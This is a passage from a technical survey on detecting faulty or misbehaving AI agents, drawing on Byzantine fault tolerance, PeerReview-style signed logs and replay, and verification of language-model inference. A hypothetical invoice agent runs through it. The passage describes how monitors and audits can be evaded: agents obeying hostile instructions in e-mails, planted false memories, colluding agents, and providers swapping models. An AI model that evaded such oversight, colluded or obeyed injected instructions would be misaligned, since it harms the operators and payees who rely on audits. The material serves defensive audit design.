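where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ten tasks with *k* = 1 and servers that can each handle eleven units, this comes to 25 machines, compared with 30 for voting. Only 22 of the 25 would run a language model, which is likely to be the expensive part.

The design assumes that messages arrive unaltered and within a known time, that receivers can verify who sent them, and that the copies' clocks agree. It also assumes that correct copies of the program make exactly the same requests. Most importantly, it assumes that no more than *k* machines are faulty and that machines fail independently. If both copies of the invoice agent produce the same wrong order, the servers will record it, and the unit will keep running and answering pings like a healthy one.

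### Listing which nodes can fail together

Setting a single threshold *f* for the number of faulty nodes means treating every combination of *f* faulty nodes as equally possible. Malkhi and Reiter replaced the threshold with a fail-prone system, a list of sets of nodes in which at least one set contains all the faulty nodes. The threshold *f* is the special case in which the list contains every set of *f* nodes. Malkhi and Reiter mention that servers in the same place, under the same administration, or on identical hardware and software could be put in the same set.

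Conditions on the list then replace the minimum numbers of nodes. With signed data, a suitable quorum system exists exactly when no three sets on the list together contain all the nodes. Without signatures, one exists exactly when no four sets do. If the list consists of all sets of *f* nodes, these conditions become *n* > 3*f* and *n* > 4*f*.

Suppose an operator runs nine agents, three on each of three language models, and expects at most two to fail at a time. Tolerating any two faults takes 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 agents, so nine would be enough if that expectation held. But if a flaw in one model can mislead all three agents that use it, each group of three can fail together, and the three groups include all nine agents. No choice of quorums will then work, even if the operator adds more agents on the same models. For signed data, adding a tenth agent on a fourth model solves the problem, because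 any three groups then leave out at least one agent. Unsigned data would require a fifth model.

This approach can also show that fewer nodes are enough. Suppose seven agents use four models, with four agents on one model and one on each of the others. If only one model goes wrong at a time, up to four agents may fail together. A plain threshold of *f* = 4 would require 13 agents for signed data, but by Malkhi and Reiter's condition seven are enough. The three agents on the other models can form a quorum without the four that share a model.

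However, the operator has to know the sets in advance. Agents running on different models may still share a prompt, a web search tool or the code that reads the supplier file, and any of these would put them in the same set. Different models can also make the same mistakes, and a software inventory would not show this.

### What voting requires of the agents

Lamport and colleagues wrote that majority voting relies on all correct processors producing the same output, which conventional programs do if they get the same input. But processors can get different inputs from the same source. In their example, two processors read a clock while it is advancing, and one gets the old time and the other the new. Two correct invoice agents could likewise disagree because somebody updated the supplier file between their reads. The operator can prevent this by giving every agent the same saved copy of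 the file.

Language models also introduce variation, so the operator has to decide which differences count as faults. Two e-mails to a supplier can have the same meaning without sharing a sentence. A payment order is easier to compare if it contains only an invoice number, an account, an amount and a currency, and leaves out dates and free-text references, which can differ harmlessly. If two agents differed harmlessly on 5% of payments, a fail-stop unit handling 40 invoices a day would stop about twice a day, and its operator would soon be tempted to switch off the comparison.

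When numbers can legitimately differ a little, the nodes can take the median. In Lamport and colleagues' algorithms, the median stays within the range of values that a working input device provided while its reading was changing. An operator could similarly take the median of several agents' estimates of next month's spending, but not of account numbers, because the middle of three different account numbers is no more likely to be right than the other two.

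Some tasks have no single right answer. Three honest agents asked to book a hotel for under $3,000 might choose three different hotels without any of them being faulty. Even if two chose the same hotel, the third would not necessarily have chosen badly. Voting could still settle narrower questions, such as whether a booking is within the budget.

When there is a right answer, voting is reliable only to the extent that the voters' errors are independent, whether the voters are language models or copies of a program. Three agents that misread a column for unrelated reasons will probably name different accounts, but three that share a faulty file reader will vote unanimously for the same wrong one. Using different models and separately written file readers would make that less likely. But if a thief had changed the account number in the supplier file, all three agents could work perfectly and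 still pay the thief. To deal with unreliable inputs, Lamport and colleagues proposed having several of them, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. Similarly, one invoice agent could read the account number from the supplier file and another from the signed contract.

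## Accountability through signed logs and replay

Voting requires several agents to do every task. An operator can instead run a single invoice agent, have it keep a log that it cannot secretly change, and let other machines check the log afterwards. PeerReview works this way. Haeberlen and colleagues designed it for networks whose nodes belong to organizations that may not trust each other.

The machines that check a node's log run a reference implementation, which is a trusted copy of the node's program. They feed it the inputs from the log and compare its outputs with those in the log, so they don't need a written list of rules.

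### Four exchanges over ten units

To illustrate the problem, Haeberlen and colleagues describe a server, B, that has 10 units of a resource such as storage space. When a client requests units, B must grant exactly the number requested if it has enough left. Otherwise, B keeps the request until enough units are free. A client must release its units before requesting more. The table adapts their examples of what can go wrong when B has two clients, A and C.

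| Exchange | What the other nodes can find out |
|---|---|
| A asks for 8 units, and B grants 5 | A can prove by itself that B is faulty |
| B grants 5 units to A and then, before A releases them, 8 to C | Each client sees a correct grant, but their combined records prove that B is faulty |
| C asks for 8 units while all 10 are free, and B does not react | C can only suspect B, because the request or the reply may be late |
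| C holds 2 units and asks for 3 more, and B grants them and tells nobody | A cannot find out that C is faulty, because B is hiding it |

The first two are commission faults and the third is an omission fault, while the fourth is non-observable for A.

### A log that a node cannot rewrite

In PeerReview, every node logs its inputs and outputs in order. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

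*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

H is the hash function, *s*ₖ is the entry's sequence number, *t*ₖ is its type, *c*ₖ is its content, and ‖ means concatenation. Changing an old entry therefore changes every hash after it.

A node commits to its log by signing an entry's sequence number and hash. Haeberlen and colleagues call this signed pair an authenticator. Anyone who holds one can ask for the log up to that entry and recompute the hashes. If the result doesn't match the signed hash, the authenticator proves that the node has tampered with its log.

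Nodes exchange authenticators with every message. When B grants 5 units to A, for example, this happens:

1. B logs the grant and computes the new hash.
2. B sends A the grant, along with the previous hash, the sequence number and its signature.
3. A recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, A discards the message.
4. A logs the grant together with B's authenticator, and returns an acknowledgement that contains an authenticator of its own.

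B can no longer deny sending the grant, and A can no longer deny receiving it. Neither can invent a message from the other, because the log entry for an incoming message must contain the sender's authenticator.

### What the witnesses check

Each node has its own set of witnesses. In the second exchange, B might try to deceive them by keeping two logs, one for its dealings with A and one for its dealings with C, each showing correct behaviour. To find such a fork, A and C forward B's authenticators to B's witnesses. From time to time, a witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks B for every entry between them. These entries should form one chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators. If B has kept two logs, some of those hashes will be missing from the chain, and B's signatures on the authenticators prove the fault.

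If B records both grants in one log, a replay reveals the fault. The log contains periodic snapshots of B's state. A witness starts the reference implementation from a recent snapshot and feeds it the messages B received. When the replay reaches C's request, the reference implementation has only 5 units left, so it keeps the request waiting, but B's log shows a grant of 8. The witness can send the authenticator and this part of the log to any other node, which can repeat the replay and get the same result.

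Witnesses also guard against accomplices. B's log contains the authenticators that B received from its clients, and B's witnesses send these to the clients' own witnesses. If B has logged C's request for 3 more units, C's witnesses will receive evidence of it. B can protect C only by leaving the request out of its log, which makes B faulty too. Like Cai and Phan, Haeberlen and colleagues consider faults hidden this way to have little practical relevance. But an invoice agent and a supplier's agent could secretly agree on inflated prices, and every payment would match its invoice.

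If B does not acknowledge C's request, C sends the request to B's witnesses, who pass it on to B and suspect B until it responds. They also suspect B while it refuses to hand over part of its log. Correct nodes can stop dealing with a suspected node until it cooperates. If B acknowledges the request but never makes the grant, replaying B's log produces a grant that the log lacks, which proves that B is faulty.

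Like a ping, a challenge to produce its log puts a node under suspicion if it stays silent. Unlike a ping, which a node can answer with almost any message, the challenge requires log entries that match the node's own signatures. If the node has broken the protocol, those entries are evidence against it. An invoice agent that had paid the wrong account therefore could not clear itself by replying promptly.

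### Suspected and exposed

A node is "exposed" when another node holds proof of its misbehaviour. It is "suspected" when, as far as the other node knows, it hasn't answered a message or a challenge. Exposure is permanent, but suspicion ends when the node gives a valid answer.

The formal guarantees use two more terms. A node is "detectably ignorant" if it never acknowledges a message from a correct node. It is "detectably faulty" if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, even indirectly through a chain of other nodes. The nodes in such a chain are its accomplices, whether or not they intend to help. PeerReview guarantees completeness in two parts:

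- Every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty because of some message, every correct node eventually exposes some faulty accomplice with respect to that message, or suspects it forever.

It also guarantees accuracy. No correct node suspects another correct node forever, and no correct node ever exposes another.

The second part of completeness guarantees that the witnesses will catch some faulty node, but not necessarily the one that started the trouble. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, an earlier paper that sketches the system, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel acknowledge that a detectably faulty node might never be detected. But because some faulty node always is, a finite number of them can affect the correct nodes for only a finite time.

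These guarantees require, among other things, that each node's program be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Engineers can often achieve this in ordinary software by logging the time of each event and the seed of any random number generator. Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of code to make a Linux file system deterministic. Language models are harder to replay because their outputs can vary even when the input is the same.

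Each node also needs a signing key bound to a unique identifier, since otherwise an exposed node could return under a new name. Finally, for every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses must be correct. If a faulty node has only faulty witnesses, they may overlook its faults, but even then no correct node will expose another correct node.

The reference implementation must also be correct. If it has the same bug as the invoice agent's file reader, it will read the same wrong column, and the replay will confirm the wrong payment. Haeberlen and colleagues did find some bugs by accident through replay, but only because those bugs appeared in just one of the two runs. Independently written versions of a program can also reveal differences. Witnesses must be able to read whatever they replay, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out code that handles keys or private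 text. An operator could hardly leave bank details out of an audit of payments, so it would need witnesses that are allowed to see them.

### Three applications and their overheads

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file server, a peer-to-peer e-mail service and a system in which viewers of a video stream forward it to each other. In the e-mail test, three faulty nodes that stored a message all claimed that it did not exist. They could have gone on doing this indefinitely without PeerReview, but the other nodes used it to expose them after their first false answer, and the service restored the message from its archive.

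In the video test, one of 100 viewers tried to avoid forwarding anything. When it refused completely, the other nodes stopped sending it the stream. When it forwarded data only after its witnesses challenged it, it still received most of the stream but had to send more traffic than a cooperative viewer.

The table shows what PeerReview added in normal operation.

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
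|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty file-server request | 78 microseconds | 1,624 microseconds |
| File-server throughput, two witnesses per server | full | about one third |
| Traffic per e-mail node, five witnesses per node | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Log growth per e-mail node | none | 14.4 megabytes per hour |

Creating and checking signatures took nearly all of the extra time. An empty request is the worst case, and 1.5 milliseconds would hardly matter for an AI agent that waits several seconds for a language model.

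The loss of throughput would matter more. Each file server also had to replay the work of two others, which tripled its work. During short bursts of requests, the servers came close to full speed by postponing audits until the load fell. But they still had to do those audits later, and an operator whose witnesses repeated every call to a language model would pay for each call several times. In an expanded version of their paper, Haeberlen and colleagues mention an earlier system, Repeat and Compare, in which trusted verifiers reproduce only a random sample of the content. That costs less, but the sample could easily miss a single bad payment.

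### How chance reduces the traffic

In large networks, traffic becomes the main obstacle. If up to a fraction φ of *N* nodes may be faulty, each node needs φ*N* witnesses to guarantee that every faulty node has a correct witness. The consistency check sends authenticators from one node's witnesses to another's, so its traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses and therefore with *N*². Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the e-mail service could support about 130 nodes with ordinary broadband connections if 10% of them might be faulty.

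Far fewer witnesses are enough if the operator accepts a small risk. If faulty nodes are spread at random, all ψ witnesses of a given node are faulty with probability φ^ψ. To keep the chance that this happens anywhere in the network at *P*, each node needs

ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln φ⌉ witnesses.

The table applies this formula to φ = 10% and a risk of one in a million.

| Nodes | Witnesses per node for certainty | Witnesses per node at a risk of one in a million |
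|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

A network ten times as large needs only one more witness per node. The second change reduces traffic by forwarding only a random selection of authenticators. Most copies are redundant, so this leaves only a small chance of missing a given fault. The traffic for the consistency check then stays constant as the network grows, and the audits make the total grow with log *N*. With both changes, and a risk of one in a million for each, Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the e-mail service could grow to more than 10,000 nodes and the video system to at least 1,000.

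The formula does not hold if one flaw can affect all of a node's witnesses at once.

### Detection compared with masking

In their earlier paper, Haeberlen and colleagues compared the number of machines and messages needed to detect faults with the number needed to mask them. Castro and Liskov's protocol, which masks faults, needs 3*f* + 1 machines and 18*f*² + 9*f* + 2 messages per request to withstand *f* faults. PeerReview, which detects them, needs *f* + 1 machines and *f*² + 3*f* + 2 messages.

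| Faults | Machines, detection | Machines, masking | Messages, detection | Messages, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 92 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 191 |

The difference can be larger in practice than in the table, because nodes can combine many of PeerReview's messages into one. Detection also lets one machine answer a request immediately while the others check the answer at a quieter time. With masking, most of the machines must process each request before the client can continue, so they all need enough capacity for the peak load. It is also easier to give two machines different software and power supplies than four. Detection still works if 90% of the machines are faulty, as long as one correct machine can audit them.

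Unlike masking, detection does not prevent the user from receiving a wrong answer. An operator can combine the two by using detection to remove faulty nodes from a masking group before the group has more than it can tolerate. MPI-SWS, the German research institute behind PeerReview, describes accountability as a "safety net" for when other techniques fail.

### Detection after the harm

PeerReview detects faults only after they occur, so Haeberlen and colleagues consider it insufficient by itself where the effects are serious and irreversible, as when a machine dispenses cash. The delay depends mainly on how often the witnesses audit. In the experiments they audited every 10 seconds, but if an invoice agent's witnesses replayed its log once a night, the agent could send wrong payments all day.

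The operator could have the bank hold each payment until a witness has replayed the agent's decision. This would prevent the loss but give up the speed of answering first and checking later, and a witness that stopped responding could hold up every payment. For actions that are easy to undo, such as a change to a draft, checking afterwards may well be enough.

Haeberlen and colleagues also expect accountability to prevent some faults, because people may behave better when they know others will catch them. This could deter a computer's owner from avoiding their contribution to a shared service. It would not prevent a misread column, because nobody chose to misread it.

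### Preventing forked logs with hardware

Much of PeerReview's traffic is for detecting nodes that keep two logs. The network card described in *TNIC* makes that traffic unnecessary. The card gives each outgoing message the next number from a counter and adds a code that depends on the message, the number and a secret key. The node's own software cannot change the counter or read the key, so it cannot produce two different messages with the same number. The receiving card rejects a message if an earlier one is missing. To send the same statement to several nodes, the software has the card process it once and then sends that copy to all of them.

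The researchers used this design to build a version of PeerReview for video streaming, in which a witness audited the source after every message. The audit took about 17 microseconds, a quarter of the total delay, and slowed the system by a factor of 1.33. Throughput was 3.7 to 5 times higher than in versions that used the secure areas of ordinary processors. The researchers had too few cards for these tests, so they simulated the card's delays in software.

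The card's code, like a signature, does not show that a message is correct, so a witness would still have to replay the log to find a payment to the wrong account. The operator also has to trust the card's manufacturer, and the design works only for deterministic programs.

### Assigning blame for silence

PeerReview can only mark a silent node as suspected, however long the silence lasts. *Accountable Liveness*, by Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and two co-authors, describes a method that can go further if a majority of nodes are correct and the network is reliable more than half the time. The method is designed for groups that vote on decisions.

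Each node continuously signs and publishes a record of the messages it has received, and passes every message on to the others. Suppose messages take at most Δ to arrive while the network is reliable. If node D has the leader's proposal at time *t*, every other node must have it by *t* + Δ. If D has not seen a message by time *t*, no correct node can have had it before *t* − Δ. The group can therefore use D's record to work out that node E must have received the proposal and had no valid excuse for not voting, such as an earlier commitment to a competing proposal. If E's vote is still missing when it is due, D blames E. The protocol waits 2Δ or 3Δ between steps that would otherwise be Δ apart, to leave time for these inferences.

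If a vote stalls under a correct leader while the network is reliable, all the correct nodes blame the same faulty nodes, which make up at least a third of the group. A faulty leader could stall a vote without any other node being blamed, so the protocol chooses leaders at random and counts blame over periods long enough that most include a correct leader.

The group still does not know in which periods the network was reliable. Suppose the group has nine nodes, four of them faulty, and a decision needs seven votes. Three silent nodes are enough to block a decision, so the four faulty nodes can take turns voting, one per period. Over 100 stalled periods, 60 of them reliable, a majority may blame each faulty node in only 45. A rule that convicts any node that a majority blames in more than half of the periods would therefore convict no node.

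Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's method first discards periods that don't fit the others. In any two reliable periods, the three silent nodes include at least two of the same nodes. The method therefore keeps a period only if its list of blamed nodes shares at least two nodes with the lists of at least half of all periods. This keeps all 60 reliable periods, and any unreliable period that survives has at least two faulty nodes on its list. If no unreliable periods survive, each faulty node has majority blame in 45 of the remaining 60 periods. If all 40 survive, the faulty nodes have majority blame in an average of at least 65 of the 100 periods. In either case, at least one faulty node has majority blame in more than half of the remaining periods. A correct node never does, because it can have majority blame only in the unreliable periods. Accusations signed by a majority of the nodes then serve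 as proof.

The proof takes a long time to arrive. The researchers consider observation windows of tens of hours plausible for the internet. With a window of 20 hours, a decision counts as overdue after 20 hours, and the proof may take another 40. Such a proof could be useful for expelling members of a blockchain, but an operator whose payments had stopped would want to act much sooner, on suspicion alone.

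A node can also stay silent towards some nodes while still responding to others. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vigil* (a voting protocol unrelated to the VIGIL monitor for AI agents) that such a node can keep its good standing while depriving its targets of the votes they need. In Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's protocol, other nodes forward the missing votes, which repairs the damage but lets the silent node try again.

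Selective silence is hard to punish because outsiders can't tell whether the sender withheld a message or the receiver is pretending it never arrived. If up to *f* nodes may be faulty, *f* complaints about one node could all be lies. Cheng and colleagues proved that no protocol can always identify a node that is silent towards *f* or fewer correct nodes, even if every message between correct nodes arrives on time.

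In the protocol, each node publishes a signed list of the votes it received in every round. Two nodes count as connected only if each lists the other's vote. A node that lists a vote may have to produce the signed original, so it can't just claim to have received everything. Each node then repeatedly removes nodes with too few connections from its picture of the network, and accuses the nodes it removed. When the network is reliable, the correct nodes are all connected to each other and none of them is removed. The remaining nodes forward each other any missing votes.

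The group chooses how many targets a node may ignore before the others accuse it. In a test between Beijing and Shanghai with 31 nodes, 12 of them faulty, the limit was 15. None of the faulty nodes was convicted when each ignored 15 correct nodes, but all 12 were when each ignored 16. Silence within the limit goes unpunished, but it causes forwarding, which added 1.61 gigabytes of traffic per round in a test with 501 nodes.

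Lost messages can also make correct nodes look silent. In simulations with 61 nodes, 20 of them faulty, Cheng and colleagues compared two rules for convicting a node in a single round. With 2% of messages lost, a rule that required 21 accusations convicted 91.2% of the correct nodes. Requiring a majority reduced this to 0.002%, but with 5% of messages lost, the majority rule convicted 46.5% of them. The protocol therefore combines evidence from many rounds and discards rounds in which too many nodes accuse each other before it issues a proof for outsiders.

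The limit of *f* complaints also applies when the treasurer and the invoice agent disagree about a missing warning. A complaint from a second recipient would settle the dispute if at most one participant is faulty and the network is known to be working. Cheng and colleagues note that the limit assumes nobody can observe the links between other nodes. That assumption no longer holds if a mail gateway keeps its own log, which for a company with one invoice agent is much simpler than a voting protocol.

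## Auditing agents whose outputs vary from run to run

A PeerReview witness replays a log and checks that the output exactly matches the logged output. If it replays the invoice agent's log and gets a different payment order, somebody may have altered the log, or the language model may have answered differently. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that engineers debug ordinary software by assuming that a replay will reproduce the failure, and that this assumption does not hold for agents.

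### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every possible token, and a sampler picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. The operator can easily remove this source of variation by logging the seed of the random number generator, as PeerReview advises for ordinary programs, or by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the sampler always pick the highest-scoring token.

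Answers can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its software uses an order of addition suited to the batch's size. The scores for the invoice agent's request therefore depend slightly on how many other customers are using the server at that moment, a number the operator's log does not include.

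A small change in the scores alters the answer only if two tokens are nearly tied, but one different token can change everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches. The two answers to a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. Near-ties are rare when an agent copies a clearly labelled account number, but may well occur when it decides which of two ambiguous columns holds the current account. A replay is therefore probably least likely to reproduce the decisions that an auditor most wants to examine.

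### What reproducible answers cost

After Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed a test workload on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

The slowdown can be worse on a shared server. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to about 415. They suggest this may be why deterministic inference is used mostly for debugging and verification. Their system generates text the fast way, rechecks it in fixed-size windows and rolls back when it finds a mismatch, so only the requests that need determinism require the extra work.

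*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast software and pads every batch to the same size while the model generates text. In one test with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with a fixed order of additions and 32.6 with padding. The guarantee of repeatable outputs holds only if the hardware and software stay the same.

A "deterministic" setting also may not work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these settings in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Three of the four configurations reproduced every score exactly with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches with a Gemma model, for example when the server split a long prompt into different chunks. The researchers' own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.36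 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic setting, but more slowly than either program's ordinary setting.

A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can therefore make the invoice agent's model reproducible at a moderate cost, but one that buys access to a model depends on what its provider offers.

### Restoring everything else the agent saw

The same model with the same seed will still answer differently if its inputs have changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a replay against a tool's live data from one against a saved copy of the tool's response. Suppose the agent pays the wrong account on Monday because of an error in the supplier file, and the supplier corrects the file on Tuesday. A replay against the live file on Wednesday may produce the right payment, which would make Monday's genuine log look like a forgery. The log therefore has to include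 a copy of the file as the agent read it.

Many agents also keep notes between tasks. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a false memory can take effect long after the attack that planted it. If a forged e-mail in March leads the invoice agent to note a new account for a supplier, the agent may first use that note in June. A replay from a June snapshot will reproduce the payment without revealing the forgery, because the note is already in the snapshot. To find the cause, the auditor needs a record of when the agent wrote the note and what it had just read.

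Two runs can also reach the same decision in different ways. In one run the invoice agent might check the account against the signed contract, and in another it might skip that check and happen to choose the same account. An auditor who compares only the payments would miss the difference, while one who compares every tool call in sequence would also flag harmless changes in their order.

Another kind of replay avoids the model's variation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model's answer as a recorded input and reruns the ordinary software around it. For the invoice agent, this would show whether the software turned the model's decision into the right payment order, but would not check the decision itself. *VST* (2026), which describes a system of trading agents, uses "deterministic replay" similarly, to mean reconstructing a session from its log without rerunning the agents. An operator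 whose supplier advertises replay should ask which kind it is.

### Checking an answer within a tolerance

An auditor who can't reproduce an answer exactly can still test whether rounding explains the difference. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give a trusted copy of the model the recorded answer and compute which token the copy would have picked at each position. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so one different token doesn't invalidate the comparisons after it. The copy can also process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

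In the sampler they study, each token *i* gets the total

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is random noise computed from the seed. The sampler picks the highest total. If the trusted copy would have picked token *a* and the record contains token *b*, the gap is *z*ₐ − *z*_b. Suppose that the totals are 14.2 and 14.1. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.1. If a digit of the recorded account number has a total of only 3.0, rounding is a very unlikely explanation for the gap of 11.2.

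With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the gaps over many tokens to detect providers that had changed the model. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, and allowed 1% false alarms. For a model compressed to 4 bits per number, which is cheaper to run, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When they pooled results from different hardware, the average gap sometimes did not reveal the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

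Averaging is a drawback for an auditor of payments because one altered account number would almost disappear in an average over 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores that emphasise rare, large gaps work better for rare errors, so the auditor should also look at the largest gaps.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. The provider regularly saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values, using 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and the auditor recomputes those values. In honest runs on different hardware and software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. With a threshold of 38, the method made no errors in their tests of swapped models, altered prompts and reduced precision.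 The researchers expect slight changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

But such a fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can write any text, run the right model over it and save a valid fingerprint. If someone changed the account number in the agent's answer before the provider computed the fingerprint, TOPLOC would accept the result. Comparing tokens under a known seed would probably expose the change.

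Both methods require the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers of such companies rerun parts of the computation inside secure hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the weights. Producing an 8-megabyte proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and checking a proof of that size took 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At the default settings, however, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. The proof is designed to catch a provider that runs a cheaper model, so it could miss a change to one account number.

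*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes rerunning a large model for every answer as far too expensive. Karvonen and colleagues argue, in effect, that this is unnecessary because a wrongly configured model affects many answers, so a small random sample will reveal it. But if somebody alters a single payment, an operator that rechecks a random 1% of payments has only a 1% chance of rechecking that one.

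### When the trusted copy makes the same mistake

All these methods test whether the recorded answer came from the approved model, not whether the answer was good. Suppose a supplier's file has two columns, "account" and "settlement account", and the invoice agent takes the number from the wrong one. Nobody has tampered with the model, the prompt or the log. When the witness runs the approved model with the same file and seed, it produces a payment to the same wrong account, so the replay matches the log and the audit passes.

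Better replay technology can't solve this, because the difficulty is in defining what counts as correct. If the operator uses the model itself as the reference implementation, whatever the model chooses is correct, even the wrong column. If the operator instead defines correct as paying the right account, the mistake is a fault, but the model can't be the reference because it sometimes pays the wrong account. A program that always chose the right account could be the reference, but the operator could then use that program to make the payments.

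The table shows what a replay with the approved model and prompt would reveal, assuming the auditor has the seed and the agent's recorded inputs.

| What happened | Does the replay differ from the log? |
|---|---|
| The provider ran a cheaper model | yes, over enough tokens |
| Somebody added an instruction to the prompt and left it out of the log | usually |
| Somebody changed the account number in the log after the payment | very probably |
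| The model took the number from the wrong column | no |
| The agent obeyed a hostile instruction in a supplier's e-mail | no, because the e-mail is among the recorded inputs |
| A thief changed the supplier file before the agent read it | no, because the changed file is among the recorded inputs |

The top three rows cover real problems. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A comparison with a correct copy could have caught it. Even a perfect proof of the computation does not help with the bottom three rows, which are closer to what people usually mean by a misbehaving agent. Song explicitly excludes cases where tools return false information or a model cuts its own reasoning short. Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic system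 can still compute the wrong thing.

A matching replay helps locate the problem. If the approved model makes the same wrong payment from the same file, changing the provider or restarting the agent is unlikely to help. The operator can also use the replay as a test case, changing the prompt or the file's layout to see whether the mistake goes away.

An auditor can learn more by running the model again with new seeds, although this is no longer a replay. If the model picks the wrong column in 10% of runs on this file, five new runs will almost certainly include a right answer, and the mismatch with the log will prompt somebody to look. If it picks the wrong column in 90% of runs, the chance of at least one right answer in five falls to 41%. If it always picks the wrong column, all five runs will match the log. New seeds are therefore much more likely to reveal an occasional error than a consistent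 one, and rerunning with the original seed won't reveal either.

### Who signs and keeps the record

Every form of audit depends on a record that the agent cannot change. In PeerReview, each node signs its own log with a secret key. A language model cannot reliably keep such a key secret, because a hostile instruction in an e-mail may get the model to reveal anything it can read. The software around the model should therefore hold the key and write the log.

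*aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further by moving both tasks to a separate machine. The agent's machine holds no keys or rules. The separate service checks the agent's identity, decides whether to allow each tool call and logs the decision. The invoice agent could still ask to pay the wrong account, but it could not approve its own request or delete the log entry afterwards.

A valid signature also has to identify more than an account name. In their work on auditable claims, Zhao and co-authors call for a record of the model, tool versions and controls in force during each run. If the operator moves the invoice agent to a new model in June but keeps the same key, the signatures remain valid, but a witness that replays June's log with the old model will report differences that are not faults.

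Standards for agent identity are still in draft. Zhao and co-authors discuss a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Under this draft, an authorization server gives an agent each permission as a signed or checkable token. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window does not count as authorization by itself. The draft's minimum list of log fields includes the action that the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log that meets this minimum could therefore show that the invoice agent made a payment but not which account received it. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for many of them, but it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

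Even if a log links its entries by hashes, as PeerReview's does, somebody with full control of the database could rewrite the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* recommends that operators regularly store the latest hash somewhere that nobody can overwrite, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose. *VST* calls its log "immutable" but means only that the system never edits old entries, and it does not claim that anyone could detect such an edit.

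Engineers have already built several of these logs. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, released an open-source append-only audit trail. According to *Notarized Agents*, a product called Pipelock runs a signing program beside the agent, and the company Attested Intelligence sells a proxy that signs a receipt for every tool call. In both cases the operator controls the signer, which protects the operator from its agent but not a customer from the operator.

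*Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol that does not rely on the operator. The service signs each receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The proposal includes timings of the cryptographic operations, but these don't measure how much misbehaviour the receipts would expose. *Notarized Agents* also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. An invoice agent that never contacts the bank generates no receipt, so the operator would still need the list of approved invoices to notice a missing payment. The experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, which only an outside log revealed, is more direct evidence of what a log can catch.

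### What an auditor can check instead

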